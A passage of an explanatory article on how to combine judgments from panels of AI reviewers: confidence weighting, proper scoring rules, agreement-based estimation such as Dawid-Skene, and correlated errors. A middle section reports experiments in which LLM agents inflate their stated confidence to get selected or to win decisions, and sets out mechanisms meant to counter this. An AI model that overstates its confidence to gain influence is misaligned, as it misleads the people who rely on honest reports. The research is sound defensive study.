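Bause and colleagues use the decomposition to compare two alternatives with a panel whose weights change from item to item. Here π_j is reviewer j's changing weight, r_j is reviewer j's expected error given everyone's initial beliefs, and D is diversity under a particular set of weights. All quantities below are averages over items.

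The first theorem concerns a panel with fixed weights ψ_j. The changing weights do better if

Σ(ψ_j − π_j) r_j > D_ψ − D_π.

The left side is how much average individual error falls when weight moves to better reviewers, and the right side is how much diversity is lost as a result. In the example above, these are 0.192 and 0.026.

The second theorem concerns relying on the best single reviewer, the one with the lowest average error over all items. The panel does better if

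(r_best − r_min) + D_π > Σπ_j r_j − r_min,

where r_min is the error of whichever reviewer is best on the item at hand. The first term is large if different reviewers are good at different items. The right side, which Bause and colleagues call routing regret, is the cost of not giving all the weight to the best reviewer for each item.

Both theorems are accounting identities, so they hold whether the reviewers are good or bad. In the second condition, r_min appears on both sides and cancels, leaving r_best > Σπ_j r_j − D_π. By the decomposition, the right side is the panel's error, so the condition for the panel to beat the best reviewer is that its error is smaller than the best reviewer's. The first condition reduces in the same way to a comparison of two panels' errors.

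The theorems are still useful because they separate the quantities a designer wants to know, but they can't show that moving weight to confident reviewers helps. Bause and colleagues check the second condition on individual questions and present this as experimental verification. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the condition usually held and the discussion usually beat the best single agent. For Qwen2.5-72B, the discussion lost to the best single agent more often, mostly where the condition failed. Since the condition is an identity for weighted averages, the check mainly tests how well the fitted Friedkin-Johnsen model reproduces the discussions' outcomes.

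### A confident minority

The most attractive case for confidence weighting is one in which most of the panel shares an error and a single confident reviewer is right. Bause and colleagues observed a discussion like this and analysed a simplified version. Here is an example that meets their conditions, with five reviewers deciding which of four kinds of bug a program has:

| | Right answer | Popular wrong answer | Each of the other two |
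|---|---|---|---|
| The confident reviewer | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Each of the other four | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Equal average | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

The equal average picks the wrong answer, while the most confident reviewer picks the right one. Bause and colleagues prove that following the most confident reviewer beats every fixed set of weights in such cases if each reviewer is the competent one equally often. But they assume that the competent reviewer is always the most confident.

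The reviewers would have reported the same probabilities and confidence even if the popular answer were right, and the rule would then have followed the one reviewer that was wrong. With these numbers, and assuming one of the two leading answers is correct, following the confident reviewer has a lower squared error than the equal average only if that reviewer is right at least 63% of the time.

How often a confident reviewer is right when four others agree on a different answer depends on how independent those four are. If all five reviewers are calibrated and the four reached their answers independently, each of the four multiplies the odds in favour of the popular answer by 6, and together they multiply them by 6⁴, or 1,296. The confident reviewer divides those odds by 27, which leaves the popular answer ahead by 48 to 1. But if the four are repeating one shared judgement, it should count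 only once, and the confident reviewer is ahead by 27 to 6, an 82% chance of being right. The reviewers' confidence scores don't show whether the four judgements are independent.

### How often the choice can be wrong

Bause and colleagues also ask how reliable the choice of reviewer must be. In their example, one reviewer gives the truth a probability p and the other n − 1 spread their probability evenly, giving it u. The equal average gives it q = u + (p − u)/n. A rule that picks one reviewer, and picks an uninformative one a fraction δ of the time, has a lower squared error than the equal average if

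δ < [(1 − q)² − (1 − p)²] / [(1 − u)² − (1 − p)²].

For the yes/no item with one reviewer at 0.9 and four at 0.5, q is 0.58, and the limit is (0.1764 − 0.01)/(0.25 − 0.01) = 0.69. Picking one reviewer therefore beats averaging if the pick is wrong less than 69% of the time. A random pick would be wrong 80% of the time, so the rule only has to do a little better than chance.

The limit is this generous for two reasons. First, the informed reviewer never favours the wrong answer, although it claims only 90% confidence. If it were calibrated, it would give the truth a probability of 0.1 on one item in ten, and the limit would be 64%. Second, the four uninformed reviewers give the truth a probability of 0.5, so they do little harm when the rule picks them by mistake.

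Suppose one of those four instead gives the truth a probability of 0.1. The equal average is now 0.5, with an error of 0.25. Picking the reviewer at 0.9 gives an error of 0.01, and picking the one at 0.1 gives 0.81. To do no worse than the equal average, the choice between them can be wrong at most (0.25 − 0.01)/(0.81 − 0.01) = 30% of the time. But both reviewers are equally sure of their opposite answers, so a rule that picks the surest reviewer has to pick between them at random, which gives an average error of 0.41.

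A designer doesn't have to give one reviewer all the weight. Bause and colleagues suggest weights proportional to exp(βC), where a higher β favours confident reviewers more strongly. The log-odds formula is another option. These are the squared errors under each rule:

| Probabilities given to the truth | Equal average | exp(βC) with β = 5 | Surest reviewer alone | Log-odds sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
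| 0.9 and four at 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.1 and three at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The two opposing reviewers cancel out under either kind of confidence weighting, so neither weighting does worse than the equal average. In the second case, relying entirely on one of two equally confident reviewers does worse.

Relying only on the more confident reviewer is risky even when the difference in confidence is small. If one reviewer is 95% sure and the other is 90% sure of the opposite, and both are calibrated and independent, the more confident one is right 68% of the time. Using its judgment alone gives an expected error of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for the equal average and 0.22 for the log-odds sum.

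When a reviewer overstates its confidence, the log-odds sum can go from being more accurate than the equal average to being less accurate. If the right reviewer states 90% confidence and the wrong one states 99%, the sum has an error of 0.84, compared with 0.27 for the equal average.

### When a high number earns a high weight

A model that gives one verdict and has no stake in the panel's decision has no obvious reason to overstate its confidence. It may have such a reason if its training rewards it when the panel adopts its verdict, or if it is instructed to get its verdict adopted. Developers could also benefit if panels relied more on their models.

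*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a stake. The groups had six agents running on two sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only the contributions of the two most confident agents went forward. The researchers held each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked it to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When agents were rewarded for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher than when they were neutrally asked to report again. Of the agents that could get selected by exaggerating, 95.8% did so.

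Overstating confidence can help a reviewer get its preferred outcome in a weighted vote too. Suppose one reviewer is 80% sure that a patch is acceptable, and two others are each 70% sure that it isn't. The two have a combined log-odds weight of 1.69 and the first has 1.39, so the panel rejects the patch. If the first reviewer states 85% instead, its weight rises to 1.73 and the panel accepts the patch. Assuming the original numbers were calibrated and independent, the patch had only a 42% chance of being acceptable.

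Most small exaggerations of confidence would not change the outcome. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that there are only seven distinct weighted majority rules for five voters, because different weights often let the same groups of voters win. But a reviewer whose weight is close to a point where the winning groups change can gain a lot by slightly overstating its confidence.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

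A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Squared error gives a strictly proper rule. If a reviewer believes it has a probability q of being right and states r, its expected penalty is

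q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²,

which is lowest at r = q. The logarithmic reward that Zhu and colleagues used in training is strictly proper too. Absolute error looks just as natural, but isn't proper. Its expected penalty is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, or q + r(1 − 2q), which keeps falling as r rises whenever q is above one half. A reviewer that is 51% sure does best by claiming certainty.

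*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) applies this to experts who care about their future weight. After each outcome, an algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on the expert's forecast and the outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that experts have no reason to misreport if and only if this factor is a proper scoring rule. This remains true even if experts collude to raise their total weight.

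Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example of how scoring experts by absolute error can lead them to misreport. One expert gives an event a probability of 0.49 and another is certain of it, so their beliefs together clearly favour the event. Under absolute error, the first expert reports 0, which leaves the algorithm with a tie. In the worst case over a long run, such misreporting can raise the algorithm's absolute error to four times that of the best expert. A proper rule they construct keeps it to about 3.4 times, compared with twice for the standard algorithm with honest experts.

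That result covers weight that experts earn from past forecasts. Confidence weighting instead gives a reviewer more weight on the current item as soon as it states a higher number, and a proper score can't fully offset the incentive to overstate. Zhou and colleagues show that overstating by d lowers the expected score by ηd², where η is how heavily the score counts, while crossing the cutoff brings a fixed benefit b. A reviewer therefore gains by overstating whenever b > ηd². In the patch example, overstating by five points lowers the expected score by only 0.0025 if η is 1, so even a very small benefit from winning would be enough. When Zhou and colleagues added a squared-error score to the reward for selection, the average inflation fell from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still crossed the cutoff.

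A designer could instead cancel the benefit an expert gets from influencing the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) designed payments that offset what the expert stands to gain from each possible decision, leaving only the incentive to be accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach with agents that could look up the expected payoff of every possible report. Under the squared-error score without compensation, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Compensation reduced this to 2.1%, and adding a charge for displacing better contributions reduced it to 0.8%.

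Compensation requires the designer to know how much a reviewer gains from being selected. Zhou and colleagues note that any uncompensated benefit can again reward exaggeration near the cutoff. A designer who writes the training reward at least knows what it contains, but a reward described in a prompt may not work like a real one. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling debating agents they would be rewarded for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they switched from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they switched more often.

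### Scoring without an answer key

Scoring rules also need outcomes, which the designer of a panel usually lacks. Zhou and colleagues' method needs only a random sample of them. If the designer checks 10% of the verdicts and multiplies each resulting score by ten, the expected reward for honesty is the same as if the designer had checked every verdict. The smaller the sample, the more the actual rewards vary. The designer must also choose the sample without regard to the reviewers' reports and include contributions that the panel did not use.

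If there are no correct answers to score reviewers against, scoring them against the panel's own verdict can reward overconfidence, because a reviewer's stated confidence helps determine that verdict. Suppose the panel sides with a reviewer 60% of the time when the reviewer states 60% confidence, and always when the reviewer states 100%. Both statements accurately predict the panel's verdict, but the first has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.24 and the second has none. The reviewer therefore does best by claiming certainty, whatever it believes about the work.

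*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that when a forecast can influence its own outcome, the report with the best expected score usually doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. For yes/no questions where the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as desired to a forecast that is accurate once the forecaster has made it. With more than two possible outcomes, this is impossible. Even where it works, the forecast would be accurate about the panel's verdict, which may be wrong.

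If a reviewer adds ten points to every confidence number, a designer can correct the inflation without changing the incentives by subtracting ten points. But if the reviewer states 90% both when its chance of being right is 90% and when it is 50%, no correction can separate the two cases.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, estimated how much information is lost this way. In their model, an agent reports high or low confidence in a task, and a user decides whether to pay the agent for the task or do it herself. The agent earns its fee even if it fails, but failures can damage its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would treat a failure after a confident report as bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate safely.

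They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it how likely it really was to succeed. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour lost the user and agent 68% of what they could have gained from delegation. About 70% of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who fully understood the agent's strategy could not have recovered it.

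The model in this experiment had an explicit goal of earning fees. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback can create a similar motive without anyone intending it. If so, giving reviewers no stake in the panel's decision would remove only part of their incentive to exaggerate.

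## Estimating reliability from agreement and past results

How often a reviewer agrees with the others is another possible proxy for its competence. A reviewer can raise its stated confidence at will, but its rate of agreement also depends on the other reviewers' judgments. The designer can measure agreement without an answer key once several reviewers have judged the same items.

### What agreement reveals

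Suppose reviewers A, B and C each judge whether 100 patches are acceptable. They are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time and err independently, but the designer doesn't know this. On average, A and B will agree on 74 patches, A and C on 58, and B and C on 56.

Two independent reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, their rate of agreement is a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to

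2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The three pairs give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Solving them for A gives

(2p_A − 1)² = (0.48 × 0.16) / 0.12 = 0.64,

so p_A = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. The designer has recovered all three accuracies without seeing one correct answer.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement, so the designer also has to assume that the reviewers are mostly better than chance. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that this ambiguity disappears when there are at least three possible answers and at least three reviewers whose accuracy differs from chance.

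### The Dawid-Skene method

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method for larger panels in 1979. It alternates between guessing the answers and estimating the reviewers:

1. Guess the answer to every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each reviewer's accuracy as the share of these guesses that it matches.
3. Use the estimated accuracies, through the log-odds formula, to work out how probable each answer is.
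4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each answer in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, all three reviewers agree on 44 patches. A disagrees with both others on 12, B on 14 and C on 30. The estimates develop as follows:

| | Majority as the guess | After one revision | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Accuracy of B | 86% | 84% | 80% |
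| Accuracy of C | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Chance that A is right when both others disagree with it | 34% | 42% | 60% |

C is often alone in its verdict, so its estimated accuracy falls, and B's agreement with C then counts for less. After about a dozen rounds, the method starts to choose A's verdict on the 12 patches where the others outvote it. The panel's accuracy rises from 87.6% under majority voting to 90%.

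The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can represent a reviewer that rarely rejects good work but often accepts bad work.

The method's central assumption is that reviewers err independently given the true answer. If B wrongly approves a bad patch, C must be no more likely to approve that patch than any other bad patch. Even unrelated reviewers can violate this assumption, because they tend to make mistakes on the same hard patches. Discussion also violates it, because reviewers copy one another's mistakes, so the method needs verdicts given before any discussion.

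### Ranking outputs with reviewers of unequal quality

AI reviewers often compare two outputs instead of marking one as right or wrong. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into a ranking by giving each output i a quality score s_i. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, added a number σ_k for each reviewer k:

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k)).

A reviewer with a small σ_k responds strongly to differences in quality. If one output is 1 point better than another, a reviewer with σ = 0.5 has an 88% probability of preferring it, compared with 62% for a reviewer with σ = 2. The method, BT-sigma, finds the scores and σ values that together best reproduce all the reviewers' probabilities. Reviewers whose preferences fit the common ranking therefore have more influence on it.

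Qian and colleagues tested BT-sigma with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. On SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, averaging the reviewers' probabilities produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.452 with human rankings. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model raised this to 0.494 and BT-sigma to 0.505, so most of the gain came from fitting one consistent ranking rather than from weighting the reviewers. The strongest reviewer, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 alone with the ordinary model, so the other seven added almost nothing. The pattern was similar for chat responses, where the three methods had average correlations of 0.546, 0.585 and 0.598.

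On SummEval, BT-sigma's estimate of reviewers' reliability, 1/σ, had a correlation of 0.72 with their actual performance and 0.90 with their consistency. (An inconsistent reviewer might prefer summary A to B, B to C, and then C to A.) Consistency is less valuable than accuracy, because a reviewer that always prefers the longer summary is consistent even when it is wrong.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use the same formula with γ_k in place of 1/σ_k, but rank whole models instead of single outputs. They had ten AI judges compare answers from 20 older chat models. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. The weights also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but this change means little because GPT-4 scored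 0.728 and second-placed Claude-v1 scored 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21.

In another test, Xu and colleagues put two strong judges in a panel with six weak ones. Weighting the judges raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference was the weighted model's own result on the full data, which gave the weighted method an advantage. Their simulations more generally support modelling differences between judges. When the model ignored those differences, more comparisons made the ranking more certain without making it correct.

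### Nine models without an answer key

Rozza and colleagues applied a simplified Dawid-Skene method, with one accuracy per model, to nine models of up to 3 billion parameters. The models answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice ones about science and everyday situations. Combining their answers poses the same problem as combining reviewers' judgments, although the models were not grading anyone's work. The researchers estimated each model's accuracy on half the questions, without using the correct answers, and tested the resulting weights on the other half.

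They also sampled each model eight times per question and kept the full distribution of its answers instead of only the most common one. Averaging these distributions equally is a mild form of confidence weighting, because a model that always gives the same answer contributes more to that answer than a model whose answers vary.

| Weights | Favourite answers only | Full spread over answers |
|---|---|---|
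| Equal | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| From agreement | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| From correct answers | 73.0% | 76.2% |

Weights estimated from agreement did about as well as weights estimated from an answer key. In the researchers' question-by-question comparison, the 0.6-point lead in the last column is within the range of chance once they allow for variation in fitting the weights. The best single model was right 75.0% of the time. An equal vote among all nine models did far worse than that, and a vote weighted by agreement did slightly better. Most of that improvement came from arithmetic problems, where another model in the group did better than the best model overall.

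The method could also select correct answers that lacked a majority. On a third of the questions, at least one model favoured the correct answer, but that answer was not the clear leader. The agreement weights got 55.5% of these questions right, compared with 6.2% for the majority vote. A model that agreed with the others on most questions had received enough weight to outvote them on some.

The method was less safe with small panels. When Rozza and colleagues counted a model's eight samples as a single piece of evidence, it failed in 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels. In those panels, it estimated that all three models were usually wrong, counted their votes against the answers they chose, and was right only 15.8% of the time. Counting the samples as eight pieces of evidence prevented this in every panel they tested. A designer can detect most such failures without an answer key,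 because the method's verdicts rarely match the most common answer when it fails this way.

The method gave its answers an average probability of 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were correct. It had counted answers that came from shared errors as independent confirmation.

### When shared errors look like reliability

Now suppose that reviewers B and C are each right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes, while A is still right 90% of the time. B and C agree on every patch, and A agrees with them on 58%. The agreement formula therefore estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A is 58% accurate. The Dawid-Skene method reaches the same result at its first step, since B and C are always the majority. The panel then gives its best member, A, almost no weight and follows B and C, so it is right 60% of the time.

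A more sophisticated analysis of the same verdicts couldn't correct this, because the three would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement if B and C really were always right and A were right 58% of the time. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that BT-sigma has this problem, since without correct answers it cannot distinguish "a consistent biased majority from a correct minority".

Confidence is unlikely to settle such cases, because B and C may well be confident in their shared mistakes, as Koriat's participants were on misleading questions. Ba and colleagues use the term "correlation collapse" for confident agreement that comes from a common bias.

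How much error AI reviewers share depends on the panel. The extreme case is a panel of repeated samples from one model. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation ρ between the errors of such samples, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On LLMBar, which tests whether reviewers can choose the response that better follows an instruction, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

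With correlations this high, extra votes add little. K votes with correlation ρ carry as much information as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes, by the usual formula for correlated measurements. At ρ = 0.7, five votes carry as much information as 1.3 independent votes, and adding more votes can never raise that above 1.43. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

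They also show how to predict a jury's accuracy from ρ. They let a reviewer's chance of being right vary between items around an average of p, following a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is high, s is small, and the reviewer tends to be either almost always right or almost always wrong on a given item. If a reviewer is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent votes would be right 78.4% of the time, but the corrected figure at ρ = 0.7 is 70.4%. On LLMBar, the correction reduced the median prediction error from 7.8 percentage points under independence to 0.8.

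Mixing models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries and Kohli's nine judges also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different families may not help much. When two of Rozza and colleagues' models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. The excess was 10.3 percentage points for pairs with a common training lineage and 11.6 points for pairs without one.

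### Models that allow for dependence

A designer can try to model the errors that reviewers share. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose parts influence one another. In these models, each reviewer has a tendency to vote "acceptable", and each pair of reviewers has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to both vote that way.

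If the couplings between reviewers are the same for good and bad work, the best rule is still a weighted vote that discounts redundant reviewers. If the couplings differ, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence of whether the work is good. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which every reviewer is no better than chance, but the votes are lopsided on one kind of item and evenly split on the other. A rule that treats the reviewers as independent gets no information from these votes, but one based only on how lopsided they are becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. They also prove that with some shared errors, the independence rule keeps getting a constant fraction of items wrong however many reviewers are added, even if each is better than chance.

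They report that, with six AI judges, their models beat the older methods on three tasks: rating relevance, toxicity and summaries. But the number of couplings grows quickly with the number of reviewers. Nine reviewers form 36 pairs, which means 72 couplings if good and bad work need separate ones. The extra flexibility doesn't always help. When Rozza and colleagues added to each question a tempting wrong answer that could attract several models at once, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

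Another approach flags verdicts for a human to check, without changing the weights. Ba and colleagues' risk score combines the panel's uncertainty with how poorly each reviewer's probabilities match what the rest of the panel would predict. Where possible, it also includes how much the probabilities change when the researchers swap the order of the two answers or alter the instructions. If all the reviewers preferred whichever answer came first, their votes would be unanimous, but swapping the order would reveal the bias.

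The majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 34.3% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot responses. It was wrong on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores, and on 22.2% of the half with the lowest uncertainty under the Dawid-Skene method. Swapping the order of the two responses can't reveal a bias that doesn't depend on order, such as a shared preference for long answers.

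### A small set of correct answers

A few known correct answers can distinguish between explanations that fit the same pattern of agreement. In the example where B and C make the same mistakes, A disagrees with them on 42 of 100 patches and is right on 36 of those. If B and C were always right, A would be wrong on all 42. An expert who checked five of the disputed patches would almost certainly find A right on at least one, which would rule out the possibility that B and C are always right. However, checking only disputed patches can't reveal errors that all three reviewers share.

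To set weights in general, the designer needs a random sample of items with correct answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* gives a reviewer that gets c of n such items right the weight

w = ln((c + 1) / (n − c + 1)).

Adding one to the counts of right and wrong answers keeps small samples from producing extreme weights. A reviewer with 8 right out of 10 gets 1.10, and one with 80 out of 100 gets 1.35. A reviewer with 10 out of 10 gets 2.40, where the plain log-odds formula would give an infinite weight. A second step rescales the panel's total so that the panel's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

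*Calibrate, Don't Curate* recommends keeping weak reviewers and correcting the whole panel instead of selecting the most accurate members. It measures a panel's loss as the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers in which the better one is known, the loss was 0.016 for a panel of all 38 judges and 0.019 for a panel of the best five.

These losses look suspiciously low. A loss of 0.016 means the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%, yet before the rescaling the same weighted votes picked the right answer only 73.9% of the time. Rescaling the total could produce such a low loss only if nearly all the wrong verdicts favoured the same side, for example because the correct answer usually had the same label in the data. The rescaling could then learn to favour that label regardless of the reviewers' verdicts.

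The study's accuracy figures from before the rescaling avoid this problem, and in them selection did better than weighting every judge. The best three judges were right 80.3% of the time on JudgeBench, compared with 73.9% for the weighted vote of all 38. If the judges had erred independently and the weights had been right, adding the other 35 could not have made the panel worse. The judges probably shared errors that the weighted vote counted many times.

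The doubt about the losses also applies to the study's estimates of how many labels a designer needs. The study reports a sharp improvement at about 30 labelled items. On RewardBench, a larger set of comparisons, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach a loss of 0.01, and the best five judges needed more than 300.

If a reviewer is right 80% of the time, the sampling error in its estimated accuracy is about 14 percentage points either way with 30 labels, and about 4.5 with 300. Thirty labels can therefore be enough to identify a reviewer that is close to guessing, but are too few to rank two good ones.

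*Calibrate, Don't Curate* drew its labelled items and test items at random from the same sets, so the results don't show what happens when the type of work changes. With Afrin and Shihab's small judges, corrections sometimes did harm in a new area, so a designer would probably need some new labels there.

### Reliability on each item

A fixed weight can reflect only a reviewer's average competence, but labelled data can also show which kinds of items each reviewer gets wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a separate predictor for every judge, task and criterion. Each predictor uses features such as a text's length, readability and topic to estimate the chance that the judge's score will be close to a human expert's. For each new item, the system picks the judges with the highest estimates and weights their scores in proportion to those estimates.

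The system chose from ten judges, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One task was to rate whether answers were supported by the documents a model had retrieved. These are the correlations with human ratings (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match completely):

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Equal average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
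| Fixed weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
| Weights predicted for each item | 0.68 |

Most of the gain over the equal average came from having human scores at all. Varying the weights from item to item added less on this task, but more on a task that rated whether answers were complete. On one dataset for that second task, item-by-item weights reached 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the equal average and 0.36 for fixed weights.

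The predictors detected specific weaknesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but gave too many top scores to long answers, and the system rarely chose it for the long ones.

This approach requires far more labels than fixed weights. Li and colleagues used 60% of several human-scored datasets for training and another 20% for tuning. When they trained the system on some subject areas and tested it on others, only part of what it had learned carried over. If a judge is unreliable on long financial reports, for example, the predictor may learn to associate its errors with length, or only with finance.

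### Records of similar cases

A designer can also keep a record of past verdicts and outcomes and look up the most similar cases. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, did this for debates among three agents. After each debate, the system stored the question, every agent's response in each round, and whether the response was correct. In a new debate, it retrieves earlier cases and estimates the reliability of an agent's current response as

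c = Σ (similarity × correct) / Σ similarity,

where the similarity is between the agent's current response and its response in each earlier case, and "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose the retrieved responses have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the middle one was wrong. Then c = 1.4/2.0 = 0.70. The system marks a response as high confidence if c is above 0.55 and as low confidence if it is below 0.45, and the other agents see these marks. This "confidence" comes from past outcomes, so an agent can't raise it by sounding sure.

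Adding the marks raised average accuracy over four tests by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the language model. (The paper's stated average for Gemma-3-4B implies a larger gain but doesn't match the four scores it summarises.) The marks also made correct agents less likely to give in to a wrong majority. On engineering questions that most agents first got wrong, Qwen2.5-7B agents abandoned a correct answer in 25.5% of cases with the marks and 41.0% without. On economics questions, the marks barely changed this rate.

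All three agents in a debate ran on the same language model, so their records mostly show which kinds of response tend to be right. The experiment doesn't show whether such records would identify the better of two different reviewers.

The system needs an outcome for every stored debate. Jin and colleagues took the outcomes from the answer keys of existing tests, and suggest that running code or using a checking model could provide them for other tasks. If a checking model is used, its errors will be stored too.

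The stored mathematics problems were easier than the test problems, so the test gives a limited view of what happens when the items change. The full system, which also shows agents the retrieved cases, still beat ordinary debate by 0.7 to 3.0 points on this test. Jin and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink if new tasks differ more, because the memory stays fixed once built. They also warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could strengthen a wrong consensus.

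### The methods side by side

| Basis for the weights | Information needed | Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | Reviewers are similarly good and their errors cancel out | Many weak reviewers outvote a strong one |
| Confidence | A confidence score for each verdict | The same score means the same chance of being right for every reviewer | An overconfident reviewer dominates |
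| Agreement | Several reviewers' verdicts on the same items | Reviewers err independently and are mostly better than chance | Reviewers with shared errors look reliable |
| Labelled sample | Correct answers for tens to hundreds of items | New items resemble the labelled ones | The weights go out of date, and still overcount shared errors |
| Prediction for each item | A large human-scored dataset for each task and criterion | Features of the text show where a reviewer fails | The patterns don't carry over to new subjects |
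| Record of similar cases | An outcome for every stored case | Similar cases have similar outcomes | No close match exists, or the stored outcomes are wrong |

Three of the studies compared several of these methods on the same data. The figures for Rozza and colleagues' questions, JudgeBench and RewardBench are percentages of correct answers, and those for SummEval are correlations with human rankings, multiplied by 100:

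| Method | Rozza and colleagues | JudgeBench | RewardBench | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 63.0 | 70.4 | 90.2 | 47.3 |
| Equal weights on probabilities | 71.4 | – | – | 49.4 |
| Agreement, votes only | 72.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 48.3 |
| Agreement, with probabilities | 76.9 | – | – | 50.5 |
| Correct answers, votes only | 73.0 | 73.9 | 93.6 | – |
| Correct answers, with probabilities | 76.2 | – | – | 50.2 |

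Weights estimated from agreement beat equal votes on all four datasets, but by only half a point on JudgeBench. Using correct answers to set the weights added another three points there. JudgeBench is also closer to real reviewing than Rozza and colleagues' questions, on which weights from agreement did best.

Using the reviewers' probabilities helped wherever the researchers had them, and using agreement as well helped further. The two proxies therefore provide partly different information. Agreement is an estimate of how good a reviewer is in general, while the probabilities show how sure it is about each item.

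In SummEval's last row, the researchers used human ratings to correct each reviewer's probabilities, without otherwise weighting the reviewers. This did slightly worse than BT-sigma, which used no human ratings, even though they fitted and tested the correction on the same items.

The probabilities in these comparisons came from the models' token probabilities or from repeated samples. None of the three studies included reviewers' stated confidence in their own verdicts, so they don't show how it would compare with agreement on the same panel.
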